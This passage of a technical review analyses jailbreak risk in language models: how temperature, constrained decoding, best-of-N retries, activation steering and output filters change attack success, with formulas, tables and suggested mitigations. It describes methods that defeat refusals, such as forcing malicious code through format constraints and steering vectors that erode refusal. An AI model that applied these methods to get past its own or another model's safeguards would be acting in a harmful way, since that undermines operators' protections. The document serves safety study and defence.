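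The success of these attacks at temperature 1 can't show compounding, because Park and colleagues sent direct requests only at temperature 0, where none succeeded. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) has the same gap. It tested two models given extra safety training and found that attack success rates generally rose with temperature, top-*p* and top-*k*. Temperature had the largest effect, and success rates on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts rose sharply when it exceeded 0.8.

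By contrast, *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that temperatures from 0 to 1.6 made little difference to attacks that already worked well.

### Formats with no room for a refusal

Many applications need answers in a fixed format, such as a form that other software can read. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer this through constrained decoding. The provider turns the required format into a set of rules, and at each step the rules determine which tokens may come next. The software gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

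new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (total probability of the allowed tokens), if token *i* is allowed

Suppose the model puts 99% of its probability on openings that refuse, and the format allows none of them. Decoding then rescales the remaining 1% to 100%. The model's weights and the probabilities it assigns before this step are unchanged, but the format blocks every refusal.

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested 502 requests for malicious programs without a jailbreak prompt. Restricting the output to program code raised the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 81.8% on five open models that they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on five models accessed through commercial services. GPT-5's rate rose from about 32% to between 50% and 55%, depending on the test set.

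Zhang and colleagues also had a judge check whether the code would do what the request asked. By that stricter measure, the average for the commercially hosted models rose from 11.0% to 36.6%. But on one of the two test sets, Llama 3 8B wrote working malicious code less often under the constraint (27.0%, down from 34.0%), even though its ordinary success rate rose by 21 points.

More refusal training lowered the success rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 28.4% to 5.4% without the constraint, but the rate with the constraint was still 77.4%. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the model to write unrelated, harmless code whenever it could not refuse in words, which lowered the constrained rate to 5.6%. They did not test the constraint together with jailbreak prompts.

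An operator can apply the same idea without training by giving every format a valid way to decline. For example, if the insurer's assistant must fill in a claims form, the form could include an option for requests the assistant won't handle. According to the formula, this should help because the probability that the model puts on refusing could then go to an output the form allows.

### What repeated attempts do to a small change

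If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that a model change raises *p* from 1% to 3%:

| Attempts | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 500 | 99% | nearly 100% |

A safety test that sent 50 requests once each would average 0.5 successes before the change and 1.5 after it, so it would very probably miss the difference. An attacker who made 50 attempts at one request would be about twice as likely to succeed against the changed model. Repeated attempts are therefore the main way that a small model change has a large practical effect. They magnify differences that an ordinary test is too small to detect, even when the change and the prompt don't interact in any special way.

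While *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product *Np*. Tripling *p* therefore has nearly the same effect as tripling the number of attempts, and reaching an even chance of success takes 69 attempts before the change and 23 after it. The same calculation applies to temperature. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increases the chance of at least one "Sure" in 50 attempts from 39% to 90%.

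Retries matter most when the attacker needs only one success. If 1,000 different people each ask once, the change raises the expected number of harmful answers from 10 to 30, a serious increase but only proportional to the increase in *p*. The formula also assumes that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones, which isn't true of searches such as PAIR.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

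The formula overstates the effect of retries if someone applies it to the average success rate for requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose six requests in a hundred succeed half the time and the other 94 never do, so the average success rate is 3%. After 50 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken 6% of them, while the formula gives 78%.

Howard and colleagues' results show the same effect. On average, 8.1% of sampled answers failed to preserve a refusal. If the chance of failure were the same for every prompt, ten samples would break 57% of the refused prompts, but the highest share broken for any model was 38.2%. Some of the gap arises because garbled answers count toward the 8.1% but not the 38.2%.

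Two model changes can look identical in a one-attempt test but differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose there are 100 requests that each succeed 1% of the time. One change raises every request to 3%, and another makes two requests always succeed but leaves the rest alone. Both raise the average to about 3%. After 50 independent attempts per request, 78% of requests have succeeded at least once under the first change, compared with 41% under the second.

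Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how difficulty varies from a limited number of attempts. They assumed that the requests' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to *N*^(−α). If *S*(*n*) is the success rate measured after *n* attempts, the prediction for *N* attempts is

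*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is then 84%. Treating all requests as equally difficult would give 99.99%.

Estimating each request's chance of success separately causes the opposite error. A request that never succeeds in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, although it might succeed on the 400th. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, this method's estimates of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 12.0 points. Feng and colleagues' formula, using the same 100 attempts per request, was off by an average of 1.7 points.

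They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with repeated attempts, so a company that compares attacks on a single attempt could prepare for the wrong one. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often on the first attempt than adding suffixes written by a specially trained model. By 15 attempts the random alterations were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffixes.

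### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The random alterations come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The method keeps sending randomly altered copies of a request until one gets a harmful answer or the attempts run out. With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 89% of them against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. These models are now two years old, but the way success grew with the number of attempts is still useful.

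Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the negative logarithm of the attack success rate falls along a straight line as the number of attempts grows. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 attempts to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially as attempts accumulate, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slower power-law decline to averaging across requests. The easy requests soon succeed, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder ones, and the average follows a power law if enough requests have very small chances of success.

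Altering a jailbreak request between attempts raises the chance of success more than relying on randomness in the model's answers. On three leading models, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as repeats of the original wording when each was given 500 attempts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the final success rate on text models by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. When a successful wording was sent again at temperature 1, it worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

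Hughes and colleagues also combined the method with a second attack, which put a long series of example conversations before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but it cut the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. A fine-tune or compression that raised the chance of success per attempt in the same way would save an attacker as many attempts, but a test with one attempt per request might show a difference of only a few percentage points.

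### A model with two kinds of barrier

Best-of-N treats an attempt as a single event, but it involves two random choices. The attacker draws a rewording of the request, and the model then draws a completion. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates these using a model from physics, in which particles escape from a trap by crossing a barrier. The chance that a completion is harmful is

*p* = exp(−α − η/*T*)

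with a maximum of 1. The barrier α (unrelated to Feng and colleagues' α) belongs to the request and doesn't depend on temperature. The barrier η varies from one rewording to the next, and a higher temperature makes it easier to cross.

With *N* rewordings and *M* completions of each, the success rate is the average over requests of

1 − [average over rewordings of (1 − *p*)^*M*]^*N*

Suppose that one rewording in ten works half the time and the others never work, so the average chance of success per attempt is 5%. Twenty completions of a single random rewording produce at least one success only about 10% of the time, because nine rewordings in ten never work. Twenty different random rewordings, with one completion each, produce at least one success 64% of the time.

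The effect of raising the temperature also depends on the two barriers. Two example requests each succeed 0.67% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the one with α = 2 and η = 3 succeeds 3.0% of the time, while the one with α = 5 and η = 0 still succeeds 0.67% of the time. If the whole barrier depended on temperature, as in the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, both rates would rise to about 8%.

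Biroli tested this on 100 prompts by using data collected at temperature 1 to predict success at four temperatures. Predictions that made the whole barrier depend on temperature had four to seven times the error of predictions that kept α fixed. The simple two-token calculation therefore probably exaggerates how much temperature matters for complete answers.

The fitted values suggest that the benefit of a lower temperature depends on the model. Most of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's resistance came from η, and most of Gemma-2-9B's came from α. Under Biroli's formulas, those values imply that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce a typical request's success rate per attempt by about 42% for Llama and 23% for Gemma. An attacker could easily cancel out either reduction by making more attempts.

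Hughes and colleagues found that their attack still worked well close to temperature zero, presumably because some rewordings make a harmful answer the most likely one. The model predicts that almost no attack succeeds there, so it must be inaccurate at such low temperatures.

Biroli also disputes the power law. In the trap model, very difficult requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies, so the exponent grows with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed. In tests on two Qwen models, the trap model was fitted to 100 rewordings and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 with less than half the error of Feng and colleagues' method. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models they eventually broke most often, which also fits a growing exponent.

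These experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and mostly added random noise to the numbers that represent the request, which a black-box attacker can't do. The absolute success rates are also unreliable. When people checked a sample of one model's answers, they found that only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful. The predictions still held under a stricter judge, so the shape of the curve is better supported than the absolute success rates.

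### Settings, limits and reports

An operator can fix the decoding settings on the server so that users can't change them. This keeps an attacker from picking the weakest combination of temperature, sampling rule and format, though it can't protect weights that anyone can download. The operator also has to test the settings that customers will get. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* points out that nearly all jailbreak research uses greedy decoding, while applications usually sample. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling for 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding but only 90.3% at temperature 1.

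If an application needs a high temperature for variety, it can still use greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse. Howard and colleagues' method generates the first few tokens of the greedy answer and compares them with known refusal openings. If they match, it continues the greedy answer and returns it if it remains a refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples normally. At temperature 2.0, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. The share of refused prompts that lost their refusal in at least one of ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The method can't help against a jailbreak prompt that succeeds under greedy decoding.

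Operators can limit repeated attempts to reduce the chance that one succeeds. To keep the total chance of a jailbreak succeeding on one request below 10%, an operator could allow ten attempts if each has a 1% chance, but only three if a model change has raised that chance to 3%. The limit would have to count rewordings as well as exact repeats. An attacker could also spread attempts over several accounts, so enforcing the limit would depend partly on account monitoring.

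The number of attempts an operator expects also affects which requests to protect first. Biroli's model implies that uneven protection works better against a huge number of attempts, because a few very difficult requests remain unbroken, but worse against a small number. An operator who strictly limits attempts should therefore first protect the requests that are easiest to jailbreak.

A safety report should state the number of attempts per request, the decoding settings and the judge. The most useful way to compare a changed model with the original is by their success rates after the same number of attempts, or by the number of attempts each takes to reach a chosen rate. Feng and colleagues measured the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-8B and found that random alterations took 484 per request to succeed on 95% of the requests. Their formula had predicted 466 based on the first 200 attempts.

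The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as the attacker's successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues therefore had people review every answer flagged as a jailbreak, and any test with many attempts per request needs a similar check.

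## Activation steering as a precondition

Activation steering takes effect while the model is still processing the text, before decoding settings are applied to the probabilities it computes. Operators use it to make a model more concise, more polite or better at following a format without retraining it. In experiments, steering vectors built for harmless purposes often made models more willing to answer harmful requests. In some cases this effect was barely visible without a jailbreak prompt.

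### How steering works

At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activations *h* at each token with

*h* + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. The weights and the prompt stay the same.

The usual way to find *v* is to compare two sets of examples. To get a vector for politeness, the insurer could run the model on polite and blunt answers to the same questions, average the activations for each set and subtract the blunt average from the polite one. None of the examples has to be harmful. But the vector contains everything that distinguishes the two sets, including differences the insurer didn't intend. If the polite answers also agree with the customer more often, the vector may include some willingness to comply.

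In the refusal-margin model, adding a steering vector *v* with strength α at the layer that determines the score *w*·*h* − *b* shifts the score by α(*w*·*v*) for every request. This weakens refusal if *v* points partly against *w* and has no effect on refusal if *v* is at right angles to *w*.

### A compliance vector and a JSON vector

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two such vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, using 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attackers had only black-box access and could neither see nor change the steering.

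The first vector was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. To build it, the researchers paired each of 100 harmless instructions with one opening that complied and one that refused, then found the main direction separating the compliant openings from the refusals.

The second vector was meant to produce answers in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. It came from the average difference between 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. Its strength varied from token to token:

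*c* = *z̄* − *h*·*u*

Here *u* is the vector scaled to length 1, and *z̄* is the average of *h*·*u* for requests that included the instruction. Adding *cu* brings every token to the same value along *u*. The amount added therefore depends on the prompt, and the refusal score may not fall by the same amount for every request.

Both vectors worked as intended. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless questions from 18% to 1% for Gemma, from 9% to 6% for Llama 2 and from 2% to 0% for Llama 3. JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points.

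Steering made the models much less safe even without a jailbreak prompt. The compliance vector raised the success rate of direct harmful requests to Llama 3 from 2% to 38.5%, while the model answered only two more harmless questions in a hundred. The JSON vector has no obvious connection with refusal, yet it raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 11.5%.

The compliance vector is a less innocent example than it first appears, because Xiong and colleagues chose its strength to combine good answers to harmless questions with a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests would probably have chosen a weaker setting. This objection doesn't apply to the JSON vector, whose strength came from the formula.

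### Does steering multiply the force of an attack?

The paper calls steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Its main evidence comes from Composition-of-Principles (CoP), the automated search that three of the same researchers introduced in 2025. The table compares their results with the three baselines for combining two weaknesses.

| Model and vector | Direct requests | With CoP | Predicted: adding points | Predicted: independent routes | Predicted: adding log-odds |
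|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, compliance | 0% → 16.0% | 77.0% → 94.25% | 93.0% | 80.7% | over 98% |
| Llama 2, JSON | 0% → 11.5% | 77.0% → 88.75% | 88.5% | 79.6% | over 98% |
| Llama 3, compliance | 2.0% → 38.5% | 71.0% → 81.25% | over 100% | 81.8% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3, JSON | 2.0% → 20.0% | 71.0% → 79.5% | 89.0% | 76.3% | 96.8% |
| Gemma, compliance | 3.25% → 25.5% | 71.0% → 93.5% | 93.25% | 77.7% | 96.1% |
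| Gemma, JSON | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71.0% → 90.25% | 83.25% | 74.7% | 93.0% |

Measured in percentage points, steering showed little sign of amplifying the attack. JSON steering added 11.5 points to Llama 2's success rate without the attack and 11.75 points with it. The combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by more than the margin of error only for Gemma with the JSON vector, where the 7-point excess was barely outside that margin. For Llama 3, the combined effect fell well short of the sum with both vectors.

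Measured in log-odds, steering had a smaller effect under attack than on direct requests in all six cases. The compliance vector shifted Llama 3 by 3.4 on direct requests and by 0.6 under CoP. Without steering, none of the 400 direct requests to Llama 2 succeeded, so its true success rate is probably no higher than about 0.75%. Even at that rate, JSON steering would have shifted direct requests by 2.8, compared with 0.9 under attack. For Gemma, the differences are within sampling error.

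Only the independent-routes baseline gives the claim some support. If JSON steering and CoP were independent ways past Llama 2's refusals, steering would have produced harmful answers to 11.5% of the requests on which CoP alone failed. It did so for about half of them, cutting the failure rate from 23% to 11.25% of all requests. The four combinations for Llama 2 and Gemma exceed this baseline by 9 to 16 points, so an attack graph that used the noisy-OR rule would underestimate the risk. Llama 3's results are close to the baseline.

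CoP isn't a good attack for testing the claim, because it writes new prompts for each model and already succeeded on at least 71% of requests without steering.

PAIR and TAP had lower success rates before steering, so there was more room for an increase. Against Llama 2, compliance steering raised PAIR's success rate from 10% to 20% and TAP's from 20% to 34%, while JSON steering raised them to 14% and 26%. Each increase is smaller than the one the same vector produced on direct requests. But Xiong and colleagues tested only 50 requests, and the margins of error are about 13 to 17 points.

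The best support for the claim comes from tests on two other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compliance steering raised the success rate of direct requests from 0% to 6% and that of CoP from 62% to 84%. In a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks, it raised the direct-request rate from 0% to 2% and CoP's rate from 52% to 70%. In both models, the success rate with steering and CoP together was 16 points higher than the sum of their separate effects. These tests also used only 50 requests, so neither 16-point excess is larger than its own margin of error, although the average of the two is.

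The paper also says that steering raised attack success to as much as 99%, but the highest rate in its tables is 94.25%. The data show that an ordinary steering vector can seriously weaken a model by itself and that an attacker who knows nothing about the vector still benefits from it, but not that the attack generally increases the vector's effect.

### Evidence from inside the models

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering works mainly by changing how an answer begins, as the account of shallow alignment predicts. To test this, they collected 125 harmful answers written by another model and fed them token by token to the original and steered models. At each token they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. The divergence was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off.

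KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, but not which tokens became more or less likely. A vector that makes a model open with a JSON bracket would produce a large KL divergence at the first token whether or not the model had been about to refuse. Measuring the total probability of refusal openings before and after steering would test the explanation more directly.

Their other evidence comes from how the models represent harmful requests. In the original Llama 3, a linear classifier could easily separate harmful from harmless requests by their activations. The researchers plotted activations from a late layer using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map, and drew a line between the two groups. The harmless side contained 60.8% of the harmful requests after compliance steering and 58.2% after JSON steering.

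These percentages don't reliably measure the refusal margin. t-SNE is designed to keep similar points close together but distorts larger distances, so a line on the map doesn't correspond to a boundary inside the model. The paper describes the projection as qualitative. The percentages also match the models' behaviour poorly, since the two vectors moved nearly the same share of requests across the line but led to direct-request success rates of 38.5% and 20%. Applying the linear classifier to the full activations of the steered requests would have avoided the distortion.

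### Random and unrelated directions

If steering harms safety by pushing against a refusal direction, the damage should depend on how much the steering vector overlaps with that direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreak templates.

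Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50. The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models refuse more. The angle between the vector and the refusal direction was a much better predictor. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly a vector affected one of the jailbreak templates, but in the smallest model it explained almost none.

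Steering towards some traits protects a model. The overlap between a steering vector and the refusal direction also changes how often the model refuses harmless questions. A vector that pointed against the refusal direction reduced these refusals, and one that pointed along it sharply increased them.

Even random vectors can make a model answer harmful requests if they are large enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 harmful requests without jailbreak prompts while adding 1,000 random vectors, one at a time. On average, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. They also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features meant to represent single concepts. Of 1,000 such features, 668 led Llama-3.1-8B to answer at least five of the harmful requests, and one that stood for "brand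 identity" led it to answer 49.

These vectors, 1.5 to 2 times as long as the average activation, were much stronger than an operator would normally need. Korznikov and colleagues chose the strengths after searching for settings at which the models were vulnerable. The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The later conference version gives 1% to 13% and describes the autoencoder features as about as harmful as random vectors, rather than more harmful.

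Overlap with the refusal direction probably explains only part of the random-vector result. Like random noise in the weights, even a vector this long barely moves Llama-3-8B's activations along any one direction (typically by about 3% of their length), and it is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it. A vector this large may disrupt the model's processing, as strong activation noise did in *Aligned but Fragile*. The experiment included no jailbreak prompts, so it can't show whether random steering compounds with them.

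### Damage that direct requests barely reveal

Later studies used gentler vectors, and their results look quite different from those in *Steering Externalities*. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. They tested five ways of finding the vector and added 25 fixed jailbreak prompts to the start of 100 harmful requests. The table shows harmful answers before and after steering with a vector computed as the difference between averages.

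| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% → 7% | 45% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% → 14% | 40% → 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 13% | 8% → 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8% → 4% | 40% → 56% |

In all four models, the combined effect of steering and a jailbreak prompt exceeded the sum of their separate effects by 7 to 24 percentage points. The prompts were fixed, so a new prompt search can't explain the excess. In log-odds, steering shifted the two Llama models by similar amounts with and without a jailbreak prompt (0.9 and 1.2 for the larger model, 1.0 and 1.2 for the smaller), as expected if steering and jailbreak prompts act on a shared refusal margin.

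Gemma fits that account less well because steering made it slightly safer against direct requests but much less safe against jailbreak prompts. The same pattern appeared with all five methods, but the tests weren't independent, and the improvement on direct requests was only four points.

The way Goyal and Daumé tuned the vectors helps explain why direct requests revealed so little. They chose the strength and position that most increased answers to harmless questions without increasing answers to harmful ones. A careful developer would do much the same, and would then have a vector that passes the test used to tune it. The model's activations may explain the failure under attack. In one Qwen model, putting a jailbreak prompt before harmful requests made their activations much more like those of harmless requests, even before steering. Steering the model towards answering harmless questions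 may therefore have made it answer these harmful requests too.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, compare attacks more broadly on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Two of their vectors made the model more sycophantic and more concise. The table gives attack success rates, with the shift in log-odds in brackets.

| Attack | No steering | Sycophancy | Conciseness |
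|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 2.4% | 3.2% (+0.30) | 4.6% (+0.67) |
| Prescribed opening | 15.0% | 28.4% (+0.81) | 29.4% (+0.86) |
| Ban on refusal wording | 28.8% | 44.6% (+0.69) | 32.2% (+0.16) |
| Fictional persona | 32.3% | 43.4% (+0.47) | 54.3% (+0.91) |
| GCG | 37.9% | 40.8% (+0.12) | 17.0% (−1.09) |
| PAIR | 11.0% | 19.1% (+0.65) | 20.2% (+0.72) |
| AutoDAN | 44.4% | 66.4% (+0.91) | 70.5% (+1.10) |

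If the insurer wanted shorter answers and checked the conciseness vector with 50 direct requests, it would expect about one harmful answer before steering and two after. So it would almost certainly approve the vector, even though the vector raises AutoDAN's success rate by 26 points.

The log-odds shifts are mostly positive, but they vary too much for one number to describe a vector's effect on every attack. The conciseness vector made GCG less successful. That doesn't rule out a shared margin, because steering, like noise in the weights, may have disrupted GCG's finely tuned suffixes. This wouldn't explain the small shift for the ban on refusal wording.

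The results for Llama-3.1-8B are stronger evidence against a purely linear account. At the highest strength Li and Kasneci tested, their three main vectors raised AutoDAN's success rate by an average of 29.9 points, and reversing the vectors also raised it, by 23.6 points. If only the overlap with one refusal direction mattered, reversing a harmful vector should have made the model safer.

### Building safer vectors

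Xiong and colleagues tried a remedy called STEER-BIND, which adds harmful examples when building the compliance vector. They used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals, so that the vector would represent answering the first kind and refusing the second. They report these results for Llama 3:

| | Original | Compliance vector | STEER-BIND |
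|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Direct requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
| With CoP | 73% | 93% | 76% |

STEER-BIND removed nearly all the added risk, but the original model refused so few harmless questions that the test could hardly show whether the new vector was still useful. The new vector may be safer partly because it has less effect. The experiment covered only one model, and its figures don't quite match the main results. CoP with compliance steering succeeded on 93% of requests here and 81.25% in the main experiment, a gap about four times as large as STEER-BIND's 3-point increase under attack.

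Goyal and Daumé used the same idea for the results in their table, building vectors from examples that included harmful requests and refusals. Those examples mostly preserved refusal of direct requests, but every method still made jailbreak prompts more successful on every model. The vectors that most reduced wrongful refusals also tended to increase jailbreak success the most.

Another approach is to remove the part of a finished vector that overlaps with the refusal direction. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

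*v* − (*v*·*r*)*r*

This reduced steering's average effect on attack success by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models that Li and colleagues tested. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimizer find the direction to remove. It looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusal openings on harmful requests, while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The training requests include some with jailbreak templates. The table shows average success rates over direct requests and six attacks, three of which played no part in the training:

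| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. Both constraints were necessary. When the researchers dropped them for one Llama vector, the model refused about 50 percentage points more harmless requests than without steering. Each vector also needs its own correction. Removing the average of the directions learned for three other traits cut the sycophancy vector's added risk from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points. A correction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the jailbreak success rate below the unsteered model's.

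Operators can also steer a model towards safer behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes two methods that intervene only when a token's activations fall on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. On Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, the methods substantially restored aligned behaviour and preserved general abilities better than adding the same vector at every token.

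## Filters and monitoring outside the model

Fine-tuning, quantization, decoding settings and steering can all weaken a model's own refusals. A separate filter can still stop the harmful answer, which is why it was the only item in the insurer's attack graph that blocked every route by itself. But a filter adds much less protection if it fails on the same requests as the model.

### When both layers fail on the same requests

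A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model complies and the filter then misses the answer:

P(harm) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complied)

Suppose the insurer's model changes raise the share of harmful requests that get past refusal from 10% to 30%. The share that produce a harmful answer on the screen depends on the filter:

| Filter | Before the changes | After the changes |
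|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, independently of the model | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Misses half of the requests that defeat refusal | 5% | 15% |

The changes triple the risk in both rows, but the risk in the second row is ten times as high as in the first. A standard test of mostly plainly worded requests may not show which row applies, so the insurer has to test the filter on harmful answers from the altered model.

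A change that weakens both the model and the filter is even worse. If it raised the model's failure rate from 10% to 30% and the filter's miss rate from 5% to 50%, the risk would rise thirtyfold, from 0.5% to 15%. This could happen if the insurer had the fine-tuned model check its own answers to save money.

### What each layer checks

Four kinds of layer are in common use or under discussion, and changes to the main model affect them differently:

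| Layer | What it checks | Changes to the main model that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt, before the model answers | None |
| Output classifier | The answer, sometimes together with the prompt | All four, but only by changing the text it has to judge |
| Activation probe | The main model's internal activations | Fine-tuning, quantization and steering directly; decoding settings only through the text |
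| Account monitoring | One user's requests over time | None directly |

An input classifier is a separate model, so changing the main model doesn't change the classifier's output on a given prompt. If it misses 5% of a fixed set of prompts, at most 5% of that set can produce harmful answers, even if the main model never refuses. Attackers can search for new prompts, though, and this limit doesn't apply to those prompts.

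An output classifier can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt. Changes to the main model don't alter the classifier's weights, but they may lead the model to produce answers unlike those the classifier learned to recognise. For example, a model fine-tuned on claims conversations might write harmful advice in the style of a claims letter, and a format constraint might turn the advice into program code.

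An activation probe is a very simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of activations the main model has already computed. The refusal score is also a weighted sum of activations, so some of the changes that shift it can shift the probe's score too. The operator would need to retest the probe after each change to the model and perhaps retrain it.

A change that weakens a model's refusals doesn't necessarily weaken a probe of its activations as much. The experiments on shallow alignment showed that activations can still indicate that text is harmful while the model is writing it.

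Account monitoring uses patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the company's work on filters, suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. An attacker needs fewer attempts to succeed against a weakened model, so the monitor has less time to react.

### Two filter tests with opposite results

Kumar and colleagues, who attacked fine-tuned and quantized models with TAP, repeated all 26 of their tests behind a commercial filter. TAP's success rate fell from between 38% and 100%, depending on the model, to 0% for every model, including the 2-bit copies and the model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. The filter checked queries and responses, and stopped about 67% of harmful queries before they reached the model.

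Mehrotra and colleagues, who invented TAP, had found almost the opposite. They put their target models behind Llama Guard, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B that classifies a prompt and its answer together as safe or unsafe. If Llama Guard labeled the pair unsafe, the attacker received a refusal instead of the answer. The table shows success rates for TAP and for PAIR, the simpler search that TAP builds on.

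| Target | TAP, no filter | TAP, Llama Guard | PAIR, no filter | PAIR, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 60% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 78% | 76% |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 78% | 86% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 81% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 24% | 48% |

Adding Llama Guard reduced TAP's average success rate across all nine models only from 78% to 73%. With 50 requests per model, only PaLM-2's decrease under TAP was larger than its margin of error. PAIR's success rate fell much further against several models, so the filter's benefit depended on the attack. However, PAIR's success rate rose against Claude 3 Opus. Llama Guard could only replace answers with refusals, so this increase must come from differences between the searches with and without the filter. This suggests that the other figures are also noisier than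 their sample sizes imply.

The attack probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Both used TAP with the same 50 AdvBench requests. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the prompts, and Mehrotra and colleagues used the much weaker Vicuna-13B, so the more effective filter faced the stronger attacker.

The filters were very different. Llama Guard was a small open model that checked once, after the target had answered, while the commercial filter checked twice. Llama Guard may have been better than the TAP results suggest, because TAP tries many prompts and needs only one to succeed. If a search finds ten prompts that would get past the model, and the filter has an independent 25% chance of missing each harmful answer, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get through.

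By the same reasoning, a filter that lets nothing through during 26 sets of searches must either be extremely accurate on these topics or block a lot of messages. Kumar and colleagues didn't report how many harmless requests the filter blocked, and one that blocked every message would also have scored 0%. They also didn't explain what feedback TAP received when the filter blocked a prompt. Without useful feedback, TAP couldn't have adapted to the filter as it did to Llama Guard.

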